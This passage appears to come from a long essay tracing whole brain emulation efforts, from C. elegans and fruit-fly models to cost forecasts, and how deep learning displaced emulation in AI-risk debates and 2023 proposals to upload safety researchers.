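Bostrom thought that AI would probably arrive first even if emulation research went quickly. People on LessWrong usually judged the pace of that research by looking at the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimeter long and has 302 neurons (some recent counts give 300). Biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between these neurons in 1986, decades before they had such a map for any other animal.

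### A small brain and a long wait

Jeff Kaufman reviewed the attempts to simulate this worm in a LessWrong post, which he reworked for his blog as *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011). He found it hard to measure progress toward emulating something as large as a human brain, but easier to judge progress on the worm. Computers had been able to run 302 simple model neurons for at least as long as the map had existed, so if a map and a computer were enough, somebody should already have uploaded a worm.

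Kaufman found three projects aimed at a complete simulation, and none had got far. The most advanced, from Hiroshima University in 2004, produced a simulated worm that reacted to a poke on the head but did little else, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. The team didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction. Kaufman concluded that human emulation was probably hundreds of years away.

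Kaufman explained his arithmetic in the discussion that followed. Work on the worm had already taken 25 years, and he allowed ten more. He guessed that a human would require about 100 times as much discovery, but that early success might attract ten times as much effort, which gives 35 × 100 / 10 = 350 years. He said the error bars were very wide. Another reader thought most of the difficulty lay in understanding individual cells, regardless of their number, so anyone who could emulate a worm would be close to emulating larger brains. If a human required only twice as much discovery as a worm, the same calculation would give seven years.

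Two people who were building worm models joined the discussion. Stephen Larson coordinated OpenWorm, a group of volunteers and academics who were combining published data into an open-source model of the whole animal. David Dalrymple, then at MIT, was starting a project called Nemaload. He thought the published data, which came mostly from dead worms, were the wrong kind. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left. He planned to use optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light, to stimulate single neurons in living worms and record how the others responded. Software would choose each new stimulation based on earlier results, over thousands of trials.

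Dalrymple gave a 76 percent chance that a complete functional simulation would exist by June 2014, and a 99.8 percent chance by the start of 2020. He left the project in 2012. OpenWorm continued, but in 2015 Larson told CNN that it was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be.

*Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous niconiconi, reported that neither project had produced a working simulation and repeated Kaufman's estimate of hundreds of years. The post won a prize and was widely read. niconiconi soon added several updates, which changed the post's explanation for the lack of progress more than its conclusion. Dalrymple had said that with $1 million in seed money he wouldn't have had to cancel Nemaload when he did. Someone who heard him at a 2020 MIRI workshop recalled him saying that people could now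 develop the necessary technology, but that nobody was interested in it.

Reactions to the post also show how far opinion had moved. One reader was surprised that it treated progress on emulation as desirable, and expected most people on LessWrong to disagree. Others still wanted emulation, partly as protection against death.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Kaufman (2014) had already described the main obstacle in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, after news stories claimed that OpenWorm had put a worm's mind into a Lego robot. In a simple model, neuron *i* fires when

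Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ > *θ*ᵢ,

where *x*ⱼ is 1 if neuron *j* is firing and 0 if it isn't, *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*, and *θ*ᵢ is the threshold. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not the strengths or the thresholds.

Circuits with the same wiring diagram can behave differently, depending on the strengths of their connections and the thresholds of their neurons. Suppose a neuron receives connections from two others. If both connections have strength 1 and the neuron's threshold is 1.5, it fires only when both of the others do. If the threshold is 0.5, either one is enough. If the threshold stays at 0.5 but the second connection has strength −1, the neuron fires only when the first is active and the second is silent.

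Real worms are harder to model than this. Many of their neurons pass on graded signals instead of all-or-nothing spikes, and they also communicate through neuropeptides, molecules that can act on cells with no direct connection. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't match predictions based on the anatomy, partly because neurons also communicate outside the synapses. The experiment was close to what Dalrymple had proposed, and it appeared eleven years after he stopped.

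Recordings of normal activity don't fully solve the problem either, because many combinations of strengths and thresholds can produce the same activity. Averaging measurements from many worms can also fail, as another reader of the 2021 post pointed out. For example, a cell might work only if the densities of two ion channels multiply to 4. If one worm has densities of 1 and 4 and another has 4 and 1, both cells work. But a model built from the averages has 2.5 of each, which multiply to 6.25, so it fails.

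A model must also account for learning. Worms can learn that a certain temperature means food, and they do this without growing new neurons or connections, so Kaufman reasoned that they must change the strengths of existing connections. A model therefore needs the rules for those changes as well as the starting strengths. Every worm simulation he knew of kept the strengths fixed, and none had taken them from a particular worm.

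He proposed a test in which researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group in another, then scan and simulate both groups. If each simulated worm responded as its original had, the scan would have captured a memory. He also wanted the simulated worms to be able to learn something new. This is a much higher standard than wriggling like a worm, and much closer to what people mean by uploading.

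### From a neglected worm to the human brain

The main reply to Kaufman's pessimism was that hardly anyone had tried to emulate the worm. A reader of the 2021 post imagined a poorly funded laboratory that promised in 1970 to land a rocket upright by 1980, and failed. The reader argued that this failure would not have shown that such landings were centuries away, since SpaceX managed one in 2015. Another reader pointed out that the experimental DC-X rocket had done it in 1993 with a budget of $60 million, which if anything strengthens the argument. Kaufman answered that he had used the worm to estimate when human emulation would arrive, which was more like using rocket landings to estimate when there would be a self-sustaining colony on Mars.

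There is good evidence that brain emulation has been neglected. A leading attempt at its cheapest test, the roundworm, lacked $1 million. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that even in 2025 fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighboring fields. The stalled worm projects are therefore weak evidence that emulation is impossible or would inherently take centuries. They are stronger evidence against the forecast claim, which depends on what people will actually build, because emulation could hardly overtake AI with so little funding.

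The worm is also an unrepresentative test of how hard emulation is. In some ways it is unusually difficult, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and microscopes lose track of the neurons. In other ways it is far easier than a human, because it is tiny and transparent and learns little. Readers of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 LessWrong post, disagreed about which effect matters more. One thought that each neuron in a very small brain has a special job, while neurons in larger brains are more interchangeable, so a rough model might work better for a large brain than for a worm. Another replied that large brains may tolerate random errors but not an error that every neuron shares. Tiny doses of LSD, for example, can transform a person's mind.

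Two much better-funded projects show that money alone was not enough. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, and in 2009 he said an artificial human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of rat cortex, inferring much of the wiring from statistical rules. Markram had also secured about 1 billion euros from the European Union for the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 and aimed to simulate a human brain. It ended ten years later without doing so, though it left brain atlases, databases and computing tools that other researchers could use. According to Asterisk, its failure left a lasting stigma on brain simulation.

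Both projects tried to simulate mammalian brains before anyone had the measurements such simulations require. They don't show what the same money would have achieved with worm simulations, which researchers could have checked against the living animal much more easily.

### Worms and flies in 2026

The worm is no longer quite as neglected. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that builds on OpenWorm's work, connects 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles. As the body moves, changes in the smells around it feed back into the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But its developers checked only five of the neurons against direct electrical recordings and adjusted the connections until the network's overall activity looked right. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of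 behavior, not of the complete nervous system. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no worm simulation includes neuropeptides.

According to the same report, Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the biology. The networks could predict neural activity for about 20 seconds. Doubling the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.6, which implies that predicting two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even that would be a simulation rather than an emulation in the roadmap's sense.

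Fruit flies have produced more impressive results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult fly brain, based on a new connectome with about 140,000 neurons. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, they gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. They set the strength of each connection to

*w*ᵢⱼ = *c* × *s*ᵢⱼ × *n*ᵢⱼ,

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, *s*ᵢⱼ is +1 if the connection excites its target and −1 if it inhibits it, and *c* is a single constant for the entire brain, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts.

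This is evidence for the roadmap's hope that a wiring diagram and simple local rules can reproduce much of what a brain does. The evidence is limited because wiring determines more of a fly's behavior than a mammal's. Most of the simulated brain also stayed silent during the feeding test, and the model cannot learn.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The brain model did much less than the video suggested. As *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains, the developers read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons every 15 milliseconds and translated it into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers that could already produce these movements then moved the body. A short script that made the fly eat when it touched sugar and groom when it was dusty would have looked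 much the same. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called the fly a work in progress. Even the emulation advocates at Carboncopies rejected the upload claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading such videos can be. They linked the worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The result walked very realistically, even though a worm has no legs, so its brain could not contain instructions for using them. Realistic movement is therefore very weak evidence that a brain model is accurate if developers have trained the link between brain and body.

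A newer connectome should allow better tests. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Because the map includes the nerve cord, a model based on it could in principle control the legs without ready-made controllers. Hobbyists quickly used the map to play video games, but Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect had no real loop from sensation to movement. A more informative kind of experiment came a month later, when *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reported behavior from an untrained connectome.

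### Larger brains and missing data

The next table shows how quickly data become scarce as brains get larger. It combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, the Allen Institute and Asimov Press.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Best recording of single neurons | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, in about ten individuals | About half the neurons | 136 detailed neurons and a body |
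| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Simplified whole-brain models |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, in both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimeter of cortex | About a million neurons | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimeter of cortex | Tiny samples in patients | All 86 billion neurons, with guessed wiring |

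The human model in the last row ran at Fudan University in 2024 on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of normal speed. Its developers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the model was as large as a human brain but lacked almost all the information needed to behave like one.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reaches the same conclusion about the whole field, whose models it calls "severely data-constrained". Researchers very rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain. The best example so far is a larval zebrafish. Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus together recorded 70,000 of its neurons while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain. That work has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

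Recording is likely to remain the hardest part for mammals. A million mouse neurons sampled 20 times a second give 20 million measurements a second. Sampling all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would give 14 billion, or 700 times as many. Recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. If it kept growing at that rate, recording a whole mouse brain would become possible in about 24 years and a whole human brain in about 50. This may be physically impossible, because current optical methods reach less than a millimeter into living tissue.

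Many researchers therefore hope to work out what neurons do from images of dead tissue. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how synapses and cells of many kinds respond to stimulation, imaging the molecules in the same tissue, and training a machine learning system to predict the responses from the images. The trained system could then estimate the missing strengths and thresholds for any brain scanned in the same way. The necessary training data don't yet exist. Kording and colleagues suggest testing the method first on the retina, and using the roundworm to find out whether molecular detail improves predictions for a whole animal.

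### Falling costs and Schons's dates

The cost of mapping a brain's wiring has fallen much faster than the cost of recording its activity. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, that paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press that he found the idea of brain emulation absurd at the time. He now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million.

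Most of the difference comes from the corrections. A Google program called PATHFINDER reduces the human work by a factor of about 80, which would lower Wellcome's estimate for corrections to roughly $90–260 million. With Wellcome's imaging costs, the total would still be about $290–560 million. Reaching $100 million also requires cheaper imaging, which Schons expects from expansion microscopy, a technique that swells tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. The nonprofit E11 Bio is also developing protein labels that give each neuron its own color, making it easier to trace. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons estimates the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems the safer figure until somebody has made one.

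Schons estimates that an accurate working emulation of a fly or larval fish could arrive in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He expects AI to speed up parts of the work enormously but doubts it will shorten the whole process as much, because so many steps involve handling living or preserved tissue.

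The Allen Institute gives similar dates, but it bases them on the same report, so they are not independent support. Shiu, who co-wrote the report, owns shares in Eon Systems. Schons's date for human emulation depends heavily on the unproven step of inferring activity from structure, since recording alone would probably take longer.

People in the AI risk debate had hoped for an emulation of someone chosen for being trustworthy. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many individuals instead, so the first human emulation might be generic. He first became interested in emulation mainly because he hoped it could make AI safer, but he writes that the speed of AI development has since made him less sure.

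## How deep learning overtook emulation

Hanson never expected emulation soon, but he thought it would come before AI, which he expected to take several times as long. Slow progress in neuroscience therefore did not settle the forecast by itself, but deep learning has made his timeline for AI very hard to believe.

Deep learning means training an artificial neural network with many layers. The network starts with random connection strengths. A program compares its outputs with the desired ones, adjusts the strengths slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Engineers choose the layout and the training data, but they don't write the rules the network ends up following.

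Deep learning gave AI developers a way around the problem that had made emulation attractive. Like the porting that Hanson described, training produces a working program that nobody fully understands, but it doesn't require copying a brain.

### From recognizing images to writing software

The success of image recognition after the 2012 ImageNet contest was one of a few results that mattered most to people who wrote about AI risk. According to Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), neural networks could by then sort photographs into a thousand categories with roughly human accuracy, although they made mistakes that people wouldn't. Carlsmith was an analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funded much of the work on AI risk.

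Another was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017 from about five million games against itself. Carlsmith used it to show how much computation training takes. He also pointed out that training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make.

Language models came next. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, discussed programs that predicted what a programmer would type next. One of them used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had trained on about two million files of code. Cotra thought such programs were already slightly useful. She also described how a company might automate customer service calls by training a model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of real calls, and then improving it using people's ratings of its answers. Developers later built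 general-purpose chatbots in much the same way.

Expectations changed most clearly with the language models of the next few years. In 2020 Cotra gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050, and by 2022 she had moved that date to 2040. Lisa Thiergart, an AI alignment researcher, spoke about the rapid advances in language models at the Foresight Institute's emulation workshop in May 2023. She had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. The organizers wrote that many other people had also recently moved their AGI dates earlier. They said that earlier discussions had generally assumed emulation was a long way off, while dates for AGI had been very uncertain. It became clearer whether emulation or AI would arrive first mainly because people revised the AI dates.

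One general method had now worked on images, games, language and code, so the separate estimates for each field in Hanson's survey were a poor guide.

By 2026 AI was doing much of the work that writers had imagined uploads doing. *Lena*, a 2021 short story by Sam Hughes, describes millions of copies of one man's scanned brain doing work such as driving vehicles, writing reports and translating. A 2026 essay about the story, *Lena, or the road not taken*, points out that AI already matches or exceeds the fictional uploads at many of these tasks. AI agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures open for decades. Nobody has emulated a mouse, and the Allen Institute said in May 2026 only that human emulation might happen within our lifetime. The forecast claim can now come true only if something holds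 AI back for a long time.

Emulations would also have trouble competing for work. Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued at the 2023 workshop that they would be economically viable only if they cost no more than AGI. The essay on *Lena* argues that there will probably never be economic demand for them, because evolution didn't shape brains for modern work. On this view, using a simulated brain to write computer code makes as little sense as using a human brain for long division.

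*When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, lists a related question about what an hour of the first emulation's subjective time might cost. The median answer is $7,620, or about $305,000 for a forty-hour week. Only 41 people answered, and the range is $138 to $381,000 an hour. Prices would presumably fall later, but Hanson's economy of cheap copies requires emulations to become cheap before AI can do the same work for less.

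### The brain as a measure of computing power

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to copy a brain. In a report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked instead how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. The computer didn't have to work as a brain does, and he left out consciousness and personal identity.

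Carlsmith compared the problem to planning a bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

Carlsmith's main estimate starts with the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a model needs 1 to 100 operations to represent each signal's effect, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought this would probably also cover learning and computing whether each neuron fires. He considered it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task required more than 10²¹.

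Cotra used this work to estimate when people could afford to train *transformative AI*. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's account of her work on Astral Codex Ten, defines this as AI that causes a change as impressive as the Industrial Revolution. She guessed that running such a system would take about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of its experience. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she adjusted for how sophisticated network designs seemed in 2020.

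| Estimate | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus range at the 2007 Oxford workshop | Emulate an individual brain | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ |
| Carlsmith | Do any cognitive task a brain can do | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Cotra | Run a transformative AI | About 10¹⁶ |

These estimates imply very different hardware costs. In 2020 a graphics chip that could perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second cost around $10,000, so ten of them, for $100,000, would have provided Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. The roadmap's level 5 model needs 10²² operations a second, which would have taken a hundred million chips costing $1 trillion. Neither figure includes memory or networking, but the comparison shows how much less computing power AI might need if it doesn't have to reproduce a particular person's brain.

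Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. Cotra estimated it with a formula that amounts to

training computation = *F* × *H* × *N*.

*F* is the number of operations per second of experience. *H*, the "horizon", is how many seconds of experience the system needs before it gets feedback on its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to run a company might have to wait months. *N* is the number of horizons the system needs for training, which rises with the number of adjustable values in the network.

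For example, if *F* is 10¹⁶ and *N* is 10¹⁵, training takes 10³¹ operations with a horizon of one second and 10³⁸ with a horizon of 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. Cotra's median estimates spanned this range, and the length of the horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty.

This calculation doesn't require scanning a brain or building an accurate model of a neuron. Better neuroscience could improve the estimate of *F*, but would do little to narrow the ten-million-fold uncertainty about *H*. Someone forecasting AI this way could therefore mostly ignore progress in emulation.

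Moravec had already used the brain to estimate how much computing power AI would need. Carlsmith and Cotra connected such estimates to the cost of training, which had become a central question for AI forecasting. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, including Sandberg, Hanson, Dalrymple and Larson, who had all taken part in the debate about emulation. He warned that the people who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates, and that there was no consensus in neuroscience. Even if his numbers are right, they don't measure how hard it is to find the right software.

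### Training AI on recordings of brains

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed using the brain more directly, by training neural networks to imitate recordings of many people's brain activity. He credited the idea to a pseudonymous Reddit user, starspawn0. In *WBE and DRL* (short for whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning), he argued that this approach avoided a false choice between learning everything from scratch and copying a whole brain.

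The simplest version doesn't even record the brain. If a headset tracks where people look while they play a video game, a network can learn from their eye movements which parts of the screen matter. A more ambitious version would work roughly as follows:

1. Researchers show the same photographs to many people and record their brain activity.
2. They give the photographs to a neural network and compare its internal activity with one person's recordings.
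3. They adjust the network slightly to reduce the difference.
4. They repeat this with the other people, so that the network learns what their brains have in common.

The recordings might contain information that ordinary labels lack. Labels only identify one photograph as a cat and another as a fox, while brain activity might also show that people respond similarly to the two animals and quite differently to a truck. Branwen thought recordings could be especially useful for things people find hard to explain, such as moral judgments or a feeling of safety.

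He cited about two dozen experiments, most of them from 2014 to 2019. In some, researchers used brain waves recorded through the scalp to help a computer classify images or music, and he was surprised that this worked at all. He admitted that using more ordinary data would usually work better. But he thought it plausible that a network trained to imitate brains could reach AGI long before anyone made an emulation, since it wouldn't need a complete brain scan.

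A LessWrong commenter thought it would be strange if scientists spent decades scanning ever larger brains and nobody used the expensive data to improve AI in the meantime. Another commenter doubted that scans would help AI much without good neuron models, but conceded that training a network to imitate brain activity might avoid this problem.

Bostrom advised funding scanning because it would help AI less. The proposal is a serious objection to that advice, at least if scanning projects also collect recordings. So far, however, AI developers have made most of their progress with text, images, code and more computing power. Salamon had worried that emulation research would speed up AI, but AI has helped emulation research more than emulation research has helped AI. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of one plan for emulation, Dalrymple said that deep learning began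 to substantially speed up the conversion of brain images into connectomes in 2017.

### Learning human values from text

Text is also a record of what people think, and it is much cheaper to collect than brain activity. A language model learns to predict how text continues. Suppose a story describes a nurse who discovers that a patient has lied about his drinking. To predict what she says next, the model has to learn something about honesty, embarrassment and professional duty.

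Another LessWrong commenter compared this to *distillation*, in which developers train one neural network to reproduce another's outputs on a lot of data, making it an approximate copy of the other. If the comparison holds, a language model is in some sense an approximate copy of the people who wrote its training data.

This weakens an important part of the safety claim. Salamon had contrasted emulations, which would start with human values, with de novo AIs, which might have almost any values. Language models don't fit this contrast well. They learn a great deal about what people value, without a brain scan, before developers give them any other goal. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, doubts that emulations would reveal much about human values that researchers couldn't learn more cheaply from people and language models.

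But a system can know what people value without sharing their values. The model trained on a diary in the earlier example may write exactly what the diarist would have written about kindness, but whatever makes it do so is probably very different from what made her kind. The two might behave differently in a situation the diary never covered. Writing on the internet comes from both cruel and kind people, so developers train models further to act like helpful assistants. They also often reward models for completing tasks. This further training may teach models habits they didn't get from imitating people.

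A good emulation would reproduce both a person's behavior and its causes. The writer who organized the discussion of Dalrymple's plan therefore thought an upload could plausibly come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model. But this advantage depends on the emulation's owners keeping the original person's mind largely intact, which they might not do.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma who begins as an average of thousands of people's brain scans. Her makers adjust her by trial and error until she can think coherently. They then trick her into believing that she has escaped, watch what she does, erase her memory and change her until she behaves as they want. Bradley and Saad use the story to show how badly people might treat an emulation, but it also shows that an emulation's values could come from training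 almost as much as a language model's do.

### How brain-like deep learning is

Some people think deep learning vindicated those who expected AI to resemble the brain. The LessWrong commenter who wrote about distillation argued that Moravec and Kurzweil had been right about this and Yudkowsky wrong. On this view, the brain learns nearly everything from experience, using simple, general rules. A simple artificial network with enough computing power should therefore become intelligent too, without anyone carefully designing its thoughts. The commenter also argued that neuroscience had directly inspired many successful techniques and that others had turned out to resemble brain circuits.

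Carlsmith reported that networks trained to recognize images were among the best available predictors of activity in the visual cortex, and that the networks and the cortex detected some similar features. These features may have developed separately because they were suited to similar tasks, so the similarity doesn't show that anyone copied them from the brain.

The border between neuromorphic and de novo AI is blurry, but one useful test is what deep learning's developers needed from neuroscience. They borrowed the general idea of simple units with adjustable connections, but they did not need a connectome, accurate models of real neurons or the cortex's learning rule. According to the essay on *Lena*, the methods that eventually worked were nearly the same as those available in 2000, only on a much larger scale.

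By this test, Moravec was partly right. He doubted that people would build AI by directly imitating nervous systems, but thought biology would supply some of the answers. Kurzweil has a weaker claim to being right, because he expected brain science to reveal how the brain works by the time computers were fast enough, and deep learning succeeded without that knowledge. Hanson's forecast gets no support, since it required detailed scans and good models of the brain's cells.

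Deep learning also weakens Bostrom's argument that an AI's response to changes might be easier to predict than an emulation's, because developers don't understand large neural networks well enough to have much of an advantage in predicting them. Bostrom feared neuromorphic AI because its makers wouldn't understand how the whole system worked, and that concern applies to deep learning whether or not it counts as neuromorphic. Someone could therefore give up the forecast claim because of deep learning and still find the safety claim more convincing than before.

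### Changed minds and lost attention

There is good evidence that few people now accept the forecast claim, but much less evidence about how many ever did. The 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) give emulation a 1.3 percent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. An earlier copy of the page, from when there were 429 forecasters, shows 1.5 percent. These figures are too close together to show whether opinion had already fallen a long way.

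A change in the question's rules makes its forecast history harder to interpret. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* has no answer if neither technology exists by 2060, but before October 2018 that outcome would have counted as a "no". Someone who expected both technologies to arrive after 2060 would therefore have had a reason to give a low probability at first, even if they thought emulation would arrive first.

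Median forecasts on two separate questions put the first general AI system about 41 years before the first full human emulation. The emulation forecast is November 2073. The AI forecast was September 2032 in a March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page cited by the Longterm Wiki, down from around 2040 in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 1,800 people had answered the AI question, compared with 173 for emulation, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

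No survey seems to have asked AI risk researchers, both before and after the rise of deep learning, whether emulation would come first. The closest is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems that are capable of subjective experience and have at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The next table shows the median answers.

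| Type of system | Chance that it could be conscious in principle | Chance that it will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |

The median estimate of the chance that nobody will ever create a digital mind was 20 percent. If somebody does create one, the chance that a brain simulation comes first is a little under a quarter, based on the average answers, which were slightly higher for brain simulation.

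This is much higher than the Metaculus figure, but it doesn't mean these experts accepted the forecast claim. Someone might be sure that machine learning will reach human ability first but doubt that it will ever be conscious. 89 percent thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Respondents who discussed brain simulation mentioned failed projects such as the Human Brain Project and said money was now more likely to go to commercially useful AI. Caviola and Saad warned that their sample probably overrepresented people who considered digital minds important.

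There is little public record of individuals changing their minds, and most of it concerns when AI will arrive. Bostrom had already thought in 2014 that AI would probably come first, and Christiano had already thought emulation somewhat unlikely, so neither had much to retract as deep learning advanced. By 2019 Christiano was helping Carlsmith use the brain as evidence about computing power, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*. Shulman does not appear to have published a reversal of his views on emulation. Eth, who had supported the safety claim in 2017, later put the chance of getting emulation first, and by 2053, at about 1 percent in an online discussion of the prediction market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*. That isn't necessarily a change of mind, because someone can think emulation is safer without expecting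 it to come first.

Sandberg has kept working on emulation. The title of his talk at the 2023 workshop ended with "Too Little, Too Late?", but he was optimistic that researchers in different fields could make progress together. He later contributed to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Hanson also spoke at the workshop and still thought the age of em might begin in the next century.

Loss of attention is easier to see. In April 2024, Oxford University closed FHI, which had published the field's roadmap. The closure followed years of conflict with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, so it isn't evidence that anyone at FHI had rejected emulation. The 2023 workshop brought together about thirty researchers, and its three winning projects received $6,000 in total. Some interest remains, and the careers organization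 80,000 Hours lists emulation as a potential top priority that deserves more study.

By 2025, philosophers writing about emulation felt they had to justify the choice. Bradley and Saad first answer the objection that the subject is "out of touch with current technological trends". They accept that detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they are possible at all, but argue that progress has been better than most people realize and will probably continue, and that AI might speed it up. They add that rougher emulations and other brain-based systems could arrive sooner. Finally, they argue that people can think more fairly about emulations because useful ones aren't imminent, so nobody yet profits from ignoring their interests.

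Their story about Emma also has to explain why emulation is competitive. In the story, AI causes a series of catastrophes in the late 2030s, and governments ban any system more advanced than the best one of 2030. Researchers come to see emulation as the most promising path to AGI only after decades under the ban, and Emma enters the story in 2080.

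## Proposals since 2023 to reach emulation before superintelligence

In 2023 a small group asked whether an emergency project could produce emulations without a ban on AI like the one in Bradley and Saad's story. They didn't expect emulation to come first if nobody intervened. They wanted it because dangerous AI seemed close, nobody knew how to control it, and others might be able to trust uploaded people.

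*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* explained why uploading appealed to people who wanted the future to go well. They seemed to have two options, slowing AI down or making safety researchers more productive. Uploading offered a third, which was to copy the researchers and run them faster.

Short AI timelines also weakened the main objection to the policy claim. Participants in the Singularity Institute's 2011 workshop had worried that emulation research would produce neuromorphic AI first. The dialogue's organizer and Lisa Thiergart suggested that short timelines might make this objection moot, because neuromorphic AI has less chance to make things worse if de novo AI is about to arrive anyway. But short timelines also leave emulation researchers much less time to succeed.

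### The Oxford workshop of May 2023

Allison Duettmann, president of the Foresight Institute, and Anders Sandberg chaired a two-day workshop on the idea in Oxford. The guests included Hanson, Koene, Hayworth, Branwen and Dalrymple, along with neuroscientists, builders of brain-scanning equipment and Jan Kirchner of OpenAI. The organizers wrote in the institute's report that the strategy could work only if AGI was not extremely close and a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation without creating new dangers.

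The speakers disagreed widely about how hard the task was. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, discussed uploading a human within five years. He thought a project could scan every synapse in a brain within a year for less than $100 million. He also thought transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, could learn the brain's structure much as they learned language.

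Others thought such a scan would miss too much. The neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet complained that earlier speakers had overlooked glia, the brain cells that aren't neurons, and said nobody had adequate computational models of them. Barry Bentley reported that when the activity of two roundworm neurons is correlated, a synapse connects them in only about 1 percent of cases. Two neurons can also be correlated because both receive signals from a third, so this figure probably exaggerates how much signaling happens outside synapses.

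Working groups then drew up projects, including these:

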